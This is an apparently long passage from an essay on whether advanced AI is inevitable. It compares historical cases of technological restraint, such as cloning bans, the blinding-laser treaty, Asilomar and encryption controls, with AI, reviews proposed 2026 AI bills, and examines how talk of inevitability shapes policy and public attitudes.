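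We can therefore learn little from human cloning about technologies that bring quick power or profit. But it counts against the idea that somebody will always try. It would have taken only one reckless billionaire in a country without a ban, and as far as anyone knows, none has cloned a person.

### A weapon that armies could do without

In 1995 a Chinese state company was offering foreign buyers a laser weapon that could blind soldiers a few kilometres away. The US Army was developing a laser that a soldier could fix to a rifle. The Red Cross and human rights groups campaigned against such weapons, and in October 1995 governments agreed on a treaty that forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its rifle laser in the same month. More than 100 countries have since joined the treaty, including China, Russia and the United States.

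Thierry (2026), a researcher on the climate movement, concludes in a social-media thread on technologies that societies stopped or shrank that rivals can agree not to use a working weapon. But blinding lasers were easy to give up, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead. Governments also feared what might happen to their own troops and having to care for thousands of blinded veterans. The treaty banning these weapons still allows the lasers that governments really wanted, which dazzle people temporarily, measure distances and guide bombs. Within those limits, it has held for thirty-one years.

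### Airliners and crops

Supersonic airliners had much richer backers. In 1973, two years after Congress stopped funding an American one, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because aircraft flying faster than sound create a loud boom along the ground beneath them. The aviation authority had tested public tolerance of the booms in 1964 by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City about eight times a day for six months. Roughly a quarter of the residents it surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise.

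The ban on overland supersonic flight still let Concorde cross oceans, where it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. So cost held supersonic travel back at least as much as the law did, and most travellers had a good substitute in ordinary jets. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the aviation authority to replace the ban with a noise limit, so that quiet enough aircraft could fly supersonically over land. If they do, the ban will have delayed overland supersonic flight for about half a century, until engineers could remove much of what people objected to.

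In the United States, more than 90% of maize, soya and cotton comes from genetically modified seed. Farmers in the European Union may grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and nearly all of it grows in Spain and Portugal. Seed companies wanted to sell in Europe, and some farmers wanted the seeds. But many shoppers distrusted the crops, supermarkets removed them from their own-brand products, and the EU approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004. Since 2015 each member state has been able to ban farmers from growing modified crops, and most have done so.

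Rich, competitive economies have handled genetically modified crops very differently for more than 25 years. European farmers lost only a little from their region's restraint, because ordinary seeds also work well and subsidies shield farmers from some competition. That restraint has limits. European farmers feed their animals millions of tonnes of imported modified soya every year, and in December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants.

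### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments and ruled out a few altogether.

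As far as anyone knows, the pause held, but it lasted only some months and its organisers never meant it to be permanent. The US government turned the scientists' proposals into rules for its grant holders in 1976, then loosened them as the work proved safer than people had feared. In 1978 scientists used the method to make human insulin in bacteria.

Writers on AI often cite Asilomar, and the Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) does too. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists who disagree about a danger can pause their work to examine it. But only a few people had to agree, most of them knew one another, and much of their money came from the same government agencies. No company yet had a product to sell. The pause also did not bind military laboratories, and around that time the Soviet Union was starting a large secret programme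 to make biological weapons, partly with the new genetics.

### Trillions of dollars left on the table

Supersonic travel and human cloning may not have been very tempting. To find stronger cases, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three technologies that could have brought enormous benefits. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, also from AI Impacts, summarises the results.

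One such technology is geoengineering, here meaning releasing particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. It might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year and cost a thousandth as much. Climate scientists and campaigners have blocked even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown the method to be safe, though this is hard to show without experiments. But scientists' opinions can change quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

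Heninger found that by holding back nuclear power, some countries gave up tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives that cleaner air would have saved. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety rules raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Arthur's process of increasing returns then ran in reverse, as fewer orders meant that engineers learned less about building plants cheaply, which kept plants expensive and reduced orders further.

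The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to learn quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts thinks ethics rules persist partly because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little blame for refusing something useful.

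All three cases involve much larger sums than cloning does, but AI Impacts points out a serious weakness in them, which is that most of the gains would have gone to the public. Pfizer could not have collected the value of every life that an earlier vaccine saved, and no company can charge the world for cooler summers. The actual financial incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. But an AI company can charge each customer, and investors clearly expect it to, judging by the size of Anthropic's stock offering.

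### Abandoned projects that few people remember

Matthijs Maas has collected a long list of possible cases of restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) explains why people underestimate how common such cases are. People remember new weapons and broken treaties, but a machine that nobody built gets a footnote in a history book at most. Some abandoned ideas probably left no public record. This selection effect makes the technologies that succeeded look inevitable.

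His examples are obscure. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The Soviet leadership cancelled OGAS, a plan for a national computer network. The United States tried to improve its radio communications with a ring of half a billion copper needles in orbit, then abandoned the idea. In England, inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In the early 1990s the US military ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

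Only some of these cases involve people refusing an advantage out of concern for others, as Maas acknowledges. Cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubts about whether a machine would work explain many of the rest. Historians often can't tell these motives apart, because an abandoned project that would have worked looks much like one that would have failed. Maas warns that people too readily assume abandoned projects would have failed. But anyone collecting cases of restraint can make the opposite mistake, such as counting Teller's bomb as a sacrifice when generals saw no use for it.

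Secrecy also hides failures of restraint. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its programme until tens of thousands of people worked on it. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. If the plant had not leaked and several scientists had not defected, historians might now count Soviet biological weapons as a success for arms control.

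### Bans that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite historical cases in which controls fell short. Catholic monarchs used licences and censorship to control the printing press but didn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption (software that scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them) as if it were a weapon, but people spread it over the internet.

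The British government restricted exports of textile machines from the 1770s and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, a young cotton-mill manager, sailed for New York after memorizing the machine designs, and within about a year he had machines spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the last of the restrictions in 1843.

Barnett and colleagues also describe the encryption case fairly, though they overstate one point by saying the government was "prosecuting developers". Federal investigators spent three years on Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad in 1991, but they dropped the case without charging him. The government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials hold a spare key to every user's messages, but hardly anyone bought it. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption.

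The printing press is a weaker case than the other two. Censors failed in much of northern Europe, but the Inquisition's control of books helped keep Spain and most of Italy Catholic.

Slater's machines and Zimmermann's program both left their countries easily, one in a man's memory and the other as a file, and the people who wanted them lived outside the reach of the law. These bans are also poor evidence about restraint because Britain never stopped using spinning machines, and American banks and spies never stopped using encryption. Each government wanted to keep an advantage to itself, which gave everybody else a strong reason to get it too. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are a ban of this kind. They may slow Chinese companies for years, but they also encourage China to make its own chips. China would have less reason to do so under an agreement in which the United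 States also held back.

Barnett and colleagues are right that nuclear power had good substitutes, and substitutes made almost every successful case of restraint easier. But substitutes don't always exist before a ban. Chemical companies said for years that they had no workable alternative to CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. As Thierry points out, they found alternatives once a ban was on the way. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and refrigerators remained available. Drago's example of renewable energy is similar.

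### Five conditions

Restraint seems to last longer when few suppliers control something essential to the technology, when outsiders can see who is breaking the rules, when a substitute does most of the same job, when the technology gives its owner only a modest advantage, and when the people who would have to hold back are afraid of it. The table compares the cases on these conditions. The entries are judgements, and ten cases are too few to show how much each condition matters.

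| Technology | Few suppliers | Cheating is visible | Good substitute | Modest advantage | Shared fear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Mostly | An ally's protection, for some | No | Yes | Nine states have them |
| Human cloning | Few skilled laboratories | Not easily | Yes | Yes | Yes | No confirmed case |
| Blinding lasers | No | Yes, from the injuries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban has held since 1995 |
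| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dislike of the noise | None in service since 2003 |
| Modified crops in Europe | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Among shoppers | One crop, in a few countries |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Not easily | No | Unclear at the time | Among scientists | Paused for months |
| CFCs | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after the ban | Yes | Yes | Nearly gone |
| Soviet biological weapons | One state | No | Nuclear weapons | Unclear | Yes | Secretly built despite a treaty |
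| Textile machines | At first | No | No | No | No | Spread abroad |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | Among officials | Spread abroad |

The table gives the determinists some support. Where restraint was nearly complete and lasted for decades, the technology offered only a modest advantage and most users had alternatives. Nuclear weapons are the only case in which many countries refused an overwhelming advantage, and their restraint took security guarantees, inspections, sanctions and air strikes.

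A technology is easier to hold back when other countries can see who is developing it. Inspectors never had the power to visit Soviet laboratories, and a biological weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory. Nuclear weapons programs are easier to spot because enriching uranium for a bomb takes special equipment that a few countries make, and instruments around the world detect nuclear tests.

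### How AI compares

The most advanced AI meets one of the conditions fairly well. A few companies make the chips and the machines that print them, and Robichaud thinks computing power could be a point of control, as highly enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs. Inspectors could locate the large data centres where companies train their biggest models, but they would have more trouble learning what the computers were doing. AI Impacts notes that anyone can see when a company starts to build a nuclear reactor, while a data centre that is training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Evaluators would have to be inside the companies, or chips would need some way to report how people use them.

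A trained model is much more like encryption. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), tens of firms and countries are developing AI, which makes its risks far harder to reduce than those of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that it is harder to keep others from having AI than from having nuclear weapons, and that most uses of AI are commercial. Both objections are strong against a plan to keep today's chatbots from other countries, but weaker against limits on training the next generation of models, which only a few companies can do.

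AI's commercial advantage is the biggest obstacle to holding it back. Maas observes that governments found it easiest to drop technologies that took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. Leaving Teller's bomb unbuilt, for example, did not require anyone to give up a profitable product. AI companies, however, sell each new model as soon as it is ready, and the revenue funds part of the next one.

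Grace argues that if a superintelligent system would probably destroy the people who built it, it has no value to them, and there is no economic force to resist. But its builders would have to believe that it would probably destroy them. Some of the people running AI companies say that the danger is real and build anyway, because they think they can manage it or don't trust their rivals to. Fear of nuclear weapons spread after people had seen photographs of Hiroshima. Robichaud compares AI with nuclear science in the 1930s, when scientists could see that harm was possible but nobody knew what form it would take.

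Less dangerous AI might serve as the substitute. Drago expects a large market for AI that helps people do their jobs, because workers will pay to stay competitive with machines that could replace them. He thinks this market is strongest now, while most people still earn wages, and that if developers neglect it, such tools could become too expensive to compete, as nuclear power did. His proposal would leave companies plenty to sell, but it wouldn't remove the temptation that Barnett and colleagues describe, since a firm that needs no workers might still undercut one that gives its workers better tools.

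Limiting AI as successfully as nuclear weapons might not be enough. Nine nuclear states are much safer than 25, because the danger grows with the number of governments that could start a war. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could pose a risk to the whole world. In that case, restraint would fail if even one developer built such a system.

### Proposals in late 2026

Restraint can also be partial. Some aircraft, for example, were allowed to fly supersonically only over the sea. Most current proposals for AI are also partial. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each bill would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department, have it evaluate the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

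The mildest bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This resembles drug approval, so officials would probably be cautious for the reason AI Impacts gives, which is that they would get more blame for a harmful model than for a delayed one. But a rule about release does little about a model that escapes its developer's control or is stolen before release.

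The SAFE AI Act comes closest to restraint in development. It would place government evaluators inside companies, which would make cheating more visible, and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, those measures would begin in autumn 2028.

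As of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three. An American law would apply to the companies that make the strongest public models, whether or not they trusted one another's promises, but it couldn't bind a Chinese company training models in China.

Governments would need an agreement to do that. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI.

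The compact doesn't exist yet, and a statement of principles would bind nobody. The nuclear rules were also weak at first, and governments took more than two decades to strengthen them. The United Nations declaration on cloning never gained legal force. That seems not to have mattered, but hardly any company or government was trying to clone people.

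## Why the word is used loosely, and what it does to listeners

A legislator who thinks AI is inevitable has little reason to vote for any of these bills. But each bill would stop something specific, such as the release of a dangerous model, and that may be avoidable even if AI in general is inevitable. People who call AI inevitable often defend one claim and then draw a conclusion that needs a much stronger one.

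Imagine an executive whose company sells an AI tutor, speaking to a school board in March:

> AI isn't going away. Thousands of people already have models on their own computers, and nobody can take those back. So our tutor will be in every classroom in this district, and the question is whether your children get it this September or a year after everybody else's. A committee to write rules would only put them further behind.

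The opening is true, but it doesn't support the rest. The table lists the four details that any claim of inevitability needs, both for the claim the executive defends and for the one they use.

| Detail | What the executive defends | What the executive concludes |
|---|---|---|
| What will happen | Somebody, somewhere, will be able to run an AI model | Every classroom in the district will use this company's tutor, with no rules about how |
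| By when | At any time in the next few decades | September |
| Starting from | Now, when people already have copies | Now, before the board has voted |
| What is held fixed | Nothing destroys every copy, or every computer that could run one | The board votes yes, the state passes no law against it, and no rival sells a better tutor |

The conclusion assumes the board will vote to buy the tutor, so the executive is in effect telling the board that the tutor is inevitable if the board buys it.

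The speech also skips several steps. To use invented numbers, there might be a 99% chance that AI models will still be available in September, an 80% chance that the district then wants an AI tutor, a 25% chance that it picks this company's, and a 50% chance that it can put the tutor in every classroom in time. The chance of all four happening is about 10%. A listener who hears all four called "inevitable" may be as confident about the last as about the first, though only the first is nearly certain.

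If a parent objects, the executive can ask whether she really expects AI to disappear, though she never said it would. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of move the motte and bailey, after a medieval castle with a pleasant but hard-to-defend courtyard and a tower on a mound to retreat to.

Most people who use "inevitable" loosely probably don't notice. In everyday English, the word often means only "very likely", and listeners don't usually expect a speaker to say by when. Hindsight bias can also make people believe that the technologies they compare with AI were bound to succeed.

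### Genies in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how people talked about AI at six hearings of a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages that expressed general beliefs about AI into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies promote the country's values by building it.

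"The AI genie is already out of the bottle," said William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. He explained that companies and researchers had published the algorithms and that anybody could send AI software anywhere instantly. He was right about algorithms and software, but training the largest models also takes chips like the ones Nvidia designs, which can't be sent over the internet. So his point is a weak argument against limiting what companies train next.

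Senator Cory Booker said that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" because AI was "exploding" around the world. But AI's rapid spread doesn't show that nobody could limit it.

Leach thinks Sam Altman assumed that AI was inevitable when he spoke to senators at a hearing, though Altman never said so. Altman contrasted giving people time to get used to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out the option of not building the system. That criticism of the comparison is fair, although Altman also proposed at the hearing that a new agency license the most powerful models.

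The clearest effect on policy concerns a proposed pause. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two scientists who signed it, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified before a Senate subcommittee that July. At the hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush with few law enforcers.

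Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to give up on slowing AI or meaningfully shaping it. I think the claim about shaping goes too far, because Blumenthal was complaining about a lack of rules, and in September he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced models. But he did dismiss a pause by predicting that it wouldn't happen, without saying whether it would be a good idea. That would be reasonable for a spectator, but Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee responsible for AI and had some influence over whether a pause happened, so he was partly predicting his own behaviour.

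Leach also sees a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything more than light regulation might hold it back. The claims are compatible if they are about different events. AI might be bound to advance somewhere, while the American lead, which Dally wanted to preserve, could easily be lost. A witness who means this should say that a law might move AI development to another country, which is a claim senators can check.

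The study shows what people said more clearly than who persuaded whom. Leach argues that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators took them up. But Booker spoke of the genie at the opening hearing in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Leach gives examples of each belief without counting how often people expressed it. She also writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her own list has 21 witnesses. She classes eight of them purely as technology industry and three more as partly so.

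### What executives write

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) began with 19 people who have great power over AI, including the heads of leading companies and partners in venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. Seven had written enough about the subject to qualify, and he chose two texts by each, published between 2017 and 2025. He labelled individual sentences by the beliefs they expressed and how they responded to worries about AI.

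Ten of the 14 texts promised a much better, even utopian, future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. The study used one label for both "main" and "inevitable", so we can't tell how many of the ten treated it as inevitable. The writers also disagreed widely. The investor Marc Andreessen's two essays were almost entirely one-sided in technology's favour, while Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned furthest the other way. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Fisher and Severini class among those certain of radical change, wrote in 2024 about keeping AI under society's control.

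Some of the labels depend on how a reader interprets the wording. Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age" that in the future "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now." Pérez-Urbina accepts that "can" expresses only a possibility, but thinks the confident tone makes the outcome sound inevitable or highly likely. Barkett makes a similar point about Altman's phrase "the path to the Intelligence Age", since a path leads to a place that exists whether or not anyone walks there. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither author asked readers how they understood the essay.

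### Inevitabilism

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses "inevitabilism" for claims of inevitability that serve a company's interests. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she described how companies such as Google make money by collecting data about people and using it to predict and influence what they do. Many of these companies wanted to put connected sensors in homes, cars and streets, and said this would happen whatever anybody thought of it. Zuboff argued that they were presenting their way of making money as a property of computers, though computers could work in people's homes without sending data to an advertiser.

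Somebody with nothing to sell can believe in technological determinism. Inevitabilism, in Zuboff's sense, is what happens when a company uses that theory to present its own plans as fate. (Philosophers of science use the same word for an unrelated view, that any successful science would have reached much the same results as ours.)

Zuboff interviewed 52 specialists from 19 technology companies and asked why so many people said connected devices everywhere were inevitable. Nearly all of them thought this talk disguised economic motives. They knew the industry well, but they were guessing at other people's reasons.

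L. M. Sacasas, who writes a newsletter on technology and culture, has been collecting examples of people calling technology inevitable since the early 2010s. He named the habit a "Borg Complex", after the aliens in *Star Trek* who tell their victims that resistance is futile. Its symptoms include making grand claims without support, calling critics Luddites, and citing past worries about technology only to dismiss present ones.

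More recently, in *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (The Convivial Society), Sacasas noticed that some people who say AI is inevitable use a great deal of money and power to make sure it happens. He calls this "manufactured inevitability". Ohio State University requires students to learn to use AI, and Purdue University has made competence with AI a condition of graduating. Companies add AI to search results and software updates without being asked. A reader compared this with John Stuart Mill's argument that nobody would need to bar women from the professions if they really couldn't do the work. Similarly, if AI is bound to win on its merits, nobody should need to impose it.

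This objection doesn't apply to everyone who promotes AI while calling it inevitable. Barnett and colleagues can try to hasten something they think is coming without contradicting themselves, and a university may expect employers to want AI skills whatever it does. The objection does apply to companies that cite high adoption as proof of demand, because when a company adds AI to a product people already use, the number of users mainly shows how popular the product already was.

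Sacasas is most concerned about responsibility. He quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that the myth of inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". Isaiah Berlin had made much the same complaint about historians. Sacasas adds that people have unequal power over technology, and that talk of inevitability helps those with the most power avoid responsibility for it.

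### The self-fulfilling prophecy

Robert Merton, the sociologist who thought all discoveries were in principle multiples, also coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. In a 1948 essay he described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

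Believing that AI is inevitable could make it more likely, by attracting money and skilled people and by discouraging opposition. Barkett describes research in sociology on how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make those promises more likely to come true.

Suppose a model will cost $10 billion to build, and twenty funds can each invest $1 billion. The model will work if the company can pay for it. Each fund invests only if it expects at least nine others to. If every fund believes the model is coming, the company raises $20 billion and builds it, but if every fund doubts it, the company raises nothing. Whichever belief they share turns out to be correct, so a fund that said the model was coming could feel vindicated even though the model might never have been built.

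Opposition can fail for the same reason. Suppose 60 of 100 senators would support a limit on AI if they thought it could pass, but all of them think it can't, so none spends time on it and it doesn't pass. Blumenthal's remark about the pause could have had a small effect of this kind, because other politicians look to a committee chair to judge what is possible.

Governments can also feel bound by their own promises. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. The researchers who made the comparison thought this portrayal could reinforce itself, because governments that had invested wanted returns and those that had made promises felt pressure to keep them.

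Belief alone can't make a technology succeed. AT&T's confidence in the Picturephone and Meta's in the metaverse both attracted plenty of money, but customers stayed away. A prophecy about a technology can fulfil itself only if the technology works and people want it. The rumour was enough in Merton's example because a bank depends entirely on its depositors' confidence. It is also hard to tell how much of the money in AI comes from a belief in inevitability. Investors need only a good chance of profit, and certainty that somebody will build AGI is no reason to expect that a particular company will.

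### How people treat what they think is certain

Talk of inevitability might also change whether people like the outcome. Psychologists have tested this with elections, tuition fees and new laws.

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each survey began with one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

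Both Republicans and Democrats rated a Gore presidency as more desirable when the forecast made it look likelier. Democrats also seemed to warm to Bush as his chances improved, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The ratings of people who supported neither party did not change reliably.

A forecast of votes also shows how popular a candidate is, which could have influenced people directly. So Kay and colleagues asked 203 Stanford students about a decision that other students had no say in. The students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a tuition change over the next three years. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. Students rated a very large rise or cut as more desirable when it was more likely. The likelihood of a small change made no difference. Students who face a large, probable rise seem to become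 somewhat more accepting of it in advance, although they still much prefer a cut.

Other research suggests that people resist threats to their freedom. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, thought this reaction might depend on whether the restriction was certain. They told 76 students that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if most officials voted for it, which they probably would.

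Compared with students who had read only the experts' opinion, those who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and those who thought it was probable viewed them less favourably. The differences were largest among frequent drivers, and people who rarely drove showed neither effect.

The second experiment concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. Half of the 258 American participants read about a ban in India, which wouldn't affect them. People who read about an American ban and thought it was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them than it did to people who had read nothing about a ban. Those who thought the American ban was uncertain said phone use mattered more, whether the chance of officials voting the ban down was "quite small" or "reasonable". News of an Indian ban had no such effect.

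If this result is right, saying "inevitable" instead of "very likely" affects listeners far more than the small difference in probability suggests. An office worker told that AI will probably take over part of the job may fight it, while one told that it certainly will may decide that the work was dull anyway. A speaker who wants to avoid a fight would therefore have good reason to say "inevitable".

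The speed-limit experiment is thin evidence, however, with about 25 students in each group and p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 for the main comparisons. Its result also fits poorly with the tuition experiment, where students viewed a large rise more favourably as it became likelier, even though it was never certain. Perhaps a higher bill doesn't feel like a loss of freedom the way a ban does. Attention seems to matter too. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013) found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies if nobody had drawn their attention to the restriction, or if they had noticed it but were mentally taxed. A company that quietly adds AI to a software update may meet less resistance than one that announces it.

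Both of these lines of research used hypothetical or uncertain outcomes. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied real changes as they took effect. She surveyed people in San Francisco just before and just after the city banned the sale of plastic water bottles, and those surveyed afterwards were more positive about the ban. The samples were small, with 29 people before the ban and 50 after it, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

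Laurin also surveyed 248 smokers in Ontario twice, around the start of a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Those who took the second survey just before the ban gave much the same answers as they had the first time. Those who took it just after said they had done less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first reported. They seem to have adjusted their memories to make the ban feel like less of a loss.

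The largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the days after the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to become more positive about Trump as more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among those who had preferred another candidate and those who thought Trump performed badly at the ceremony. This makes it less likely that people were simply pleasantly surprised.

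Everybody in that study had known for weeks that Trump would be president, yet their attitudes still shifted when he took office. So being told that something is coming may change attitudes less than its arrival does. This somewhat supports Sacasas's worry about companies putting AI everywhere before people have asked for it.

None of these experiments involved AI. Participants read about a law or an election with a date, whereas someone reading an executive's essay may not believe the prediction. Laurin and colleagues suggested that how certain a restriction seems could matter more than how certain it is, and that some restrictions might be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise. On that view, a listener who suspects that "inevitable" is a sales pitch may resist more. Researchers have also had trouble repeating a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, one of the theories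 behind this work. Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, discuss what to conclude from that failure. The failure doesn't refute the studies on speed limits or tuition, but it is a reason to repeat them on a larger scale.

### Critics use the word loosely too

A claim can be true even if the speaker benefits when people believe it. Altman benefits if people believe that superintelligence is coming, and he may be right. His stake matters most when he describes something outsiders can't check, such as the abilities of a model OpenAI hasn't released. It matters much less for the argument from competition, because anyone can examine its premises.

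Some enthusiasts make bad arguments for inevitability. In the Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance faster. Its supporters claim that the second law of thermodynamics makes AGI inevitable. Under that law, the disorder of an isolated system doesn't decrease, which is true whether or not anyone builds AGI.

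Lovely answers, "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI." This is true if "inevitable" means that nothing could prevent it, but in that sense next year's smartphones aren't inevitable either, since an asteroid or a joint decision by every government could stop them. If "inevitable" means "almost certain to arrive under present conditions", Lovely's examples don't support a claim about every technology. Biologists' restraint with recombinant DNA and the absence of cloned people show that some technologies were avoidable, but not that the telephone was avoidable in 1876, given what inventors and telegraph companies already wanted.

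He also writes that "we have the agency to shape those forces", meaning the forces that drive technology. People do have some agency, and his historical cases are the right kind of evidence for it. But a reader may conclude from "there is a future in which nobody builds AGI" that "we could bring that future about", which is the school executive's mistake in reverse. To support the stronger claim, a critic has to say who "we" are, what they would stop and for how long, and whether the plan assumes that China and the United States agree.

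Other critics claim that disaster is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, one each by Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's current harms. They argue that the movements these texts represent all present AI's course as settled. Accelerationists treat progress as inevitable, people worried about extinction treat superintelligence that way, and some scholars of current harms describe injustices as so deeply built into AI that reform looks futile.

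Oldenburg and Papyshev overstate this for two of the three texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, but it also calls for an international halt to AI development, which would make no sense if nobody could prevent superintelligence. It claims only that disaster is inevitable if somebody builds such a system. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks people can reshape AI or refuse it.

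The technology researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, finds the same habit among enthusiasts and critics. Saying that social media will destroy democracy is as deterministic as saying it will bring the world together. Both sides have reasons to talk this way. Venture capitalists like certainty in a sales pitch, while certainty about harm appeals to critics' funders and makes a good opinion piece.

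Instead, boyd suggests thinking about how a technology changes the chances of different futures. Chemotherapy makes recovery more likely for some patients. A good doctor watches how the patient responds and adjusts the treatment, without promising recovery. This approach would be harder for both critics and companies, because they would have to say which outcomes AI makes more likely and then check. boyd asks why people who predict that AI will disrupt an industry don't build ways to measure whether it does.

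Even so, boyd doesn't want to get rid of confident visions altogether. Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA, found that teams project their current missions into a fixed plan for the future, which helps them work together when money and results are uncertain. Critics of AI now produce darker plans of the same kind to mobilise people against them.

Merton called a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour a "suicidal prophecy". A warning about AI can work this way only if its listeners think they can still prevent the disaster. Someone who takes "inevitable" literally has no reason to try, which is why Kennedy's forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers was more useful for including "unless".
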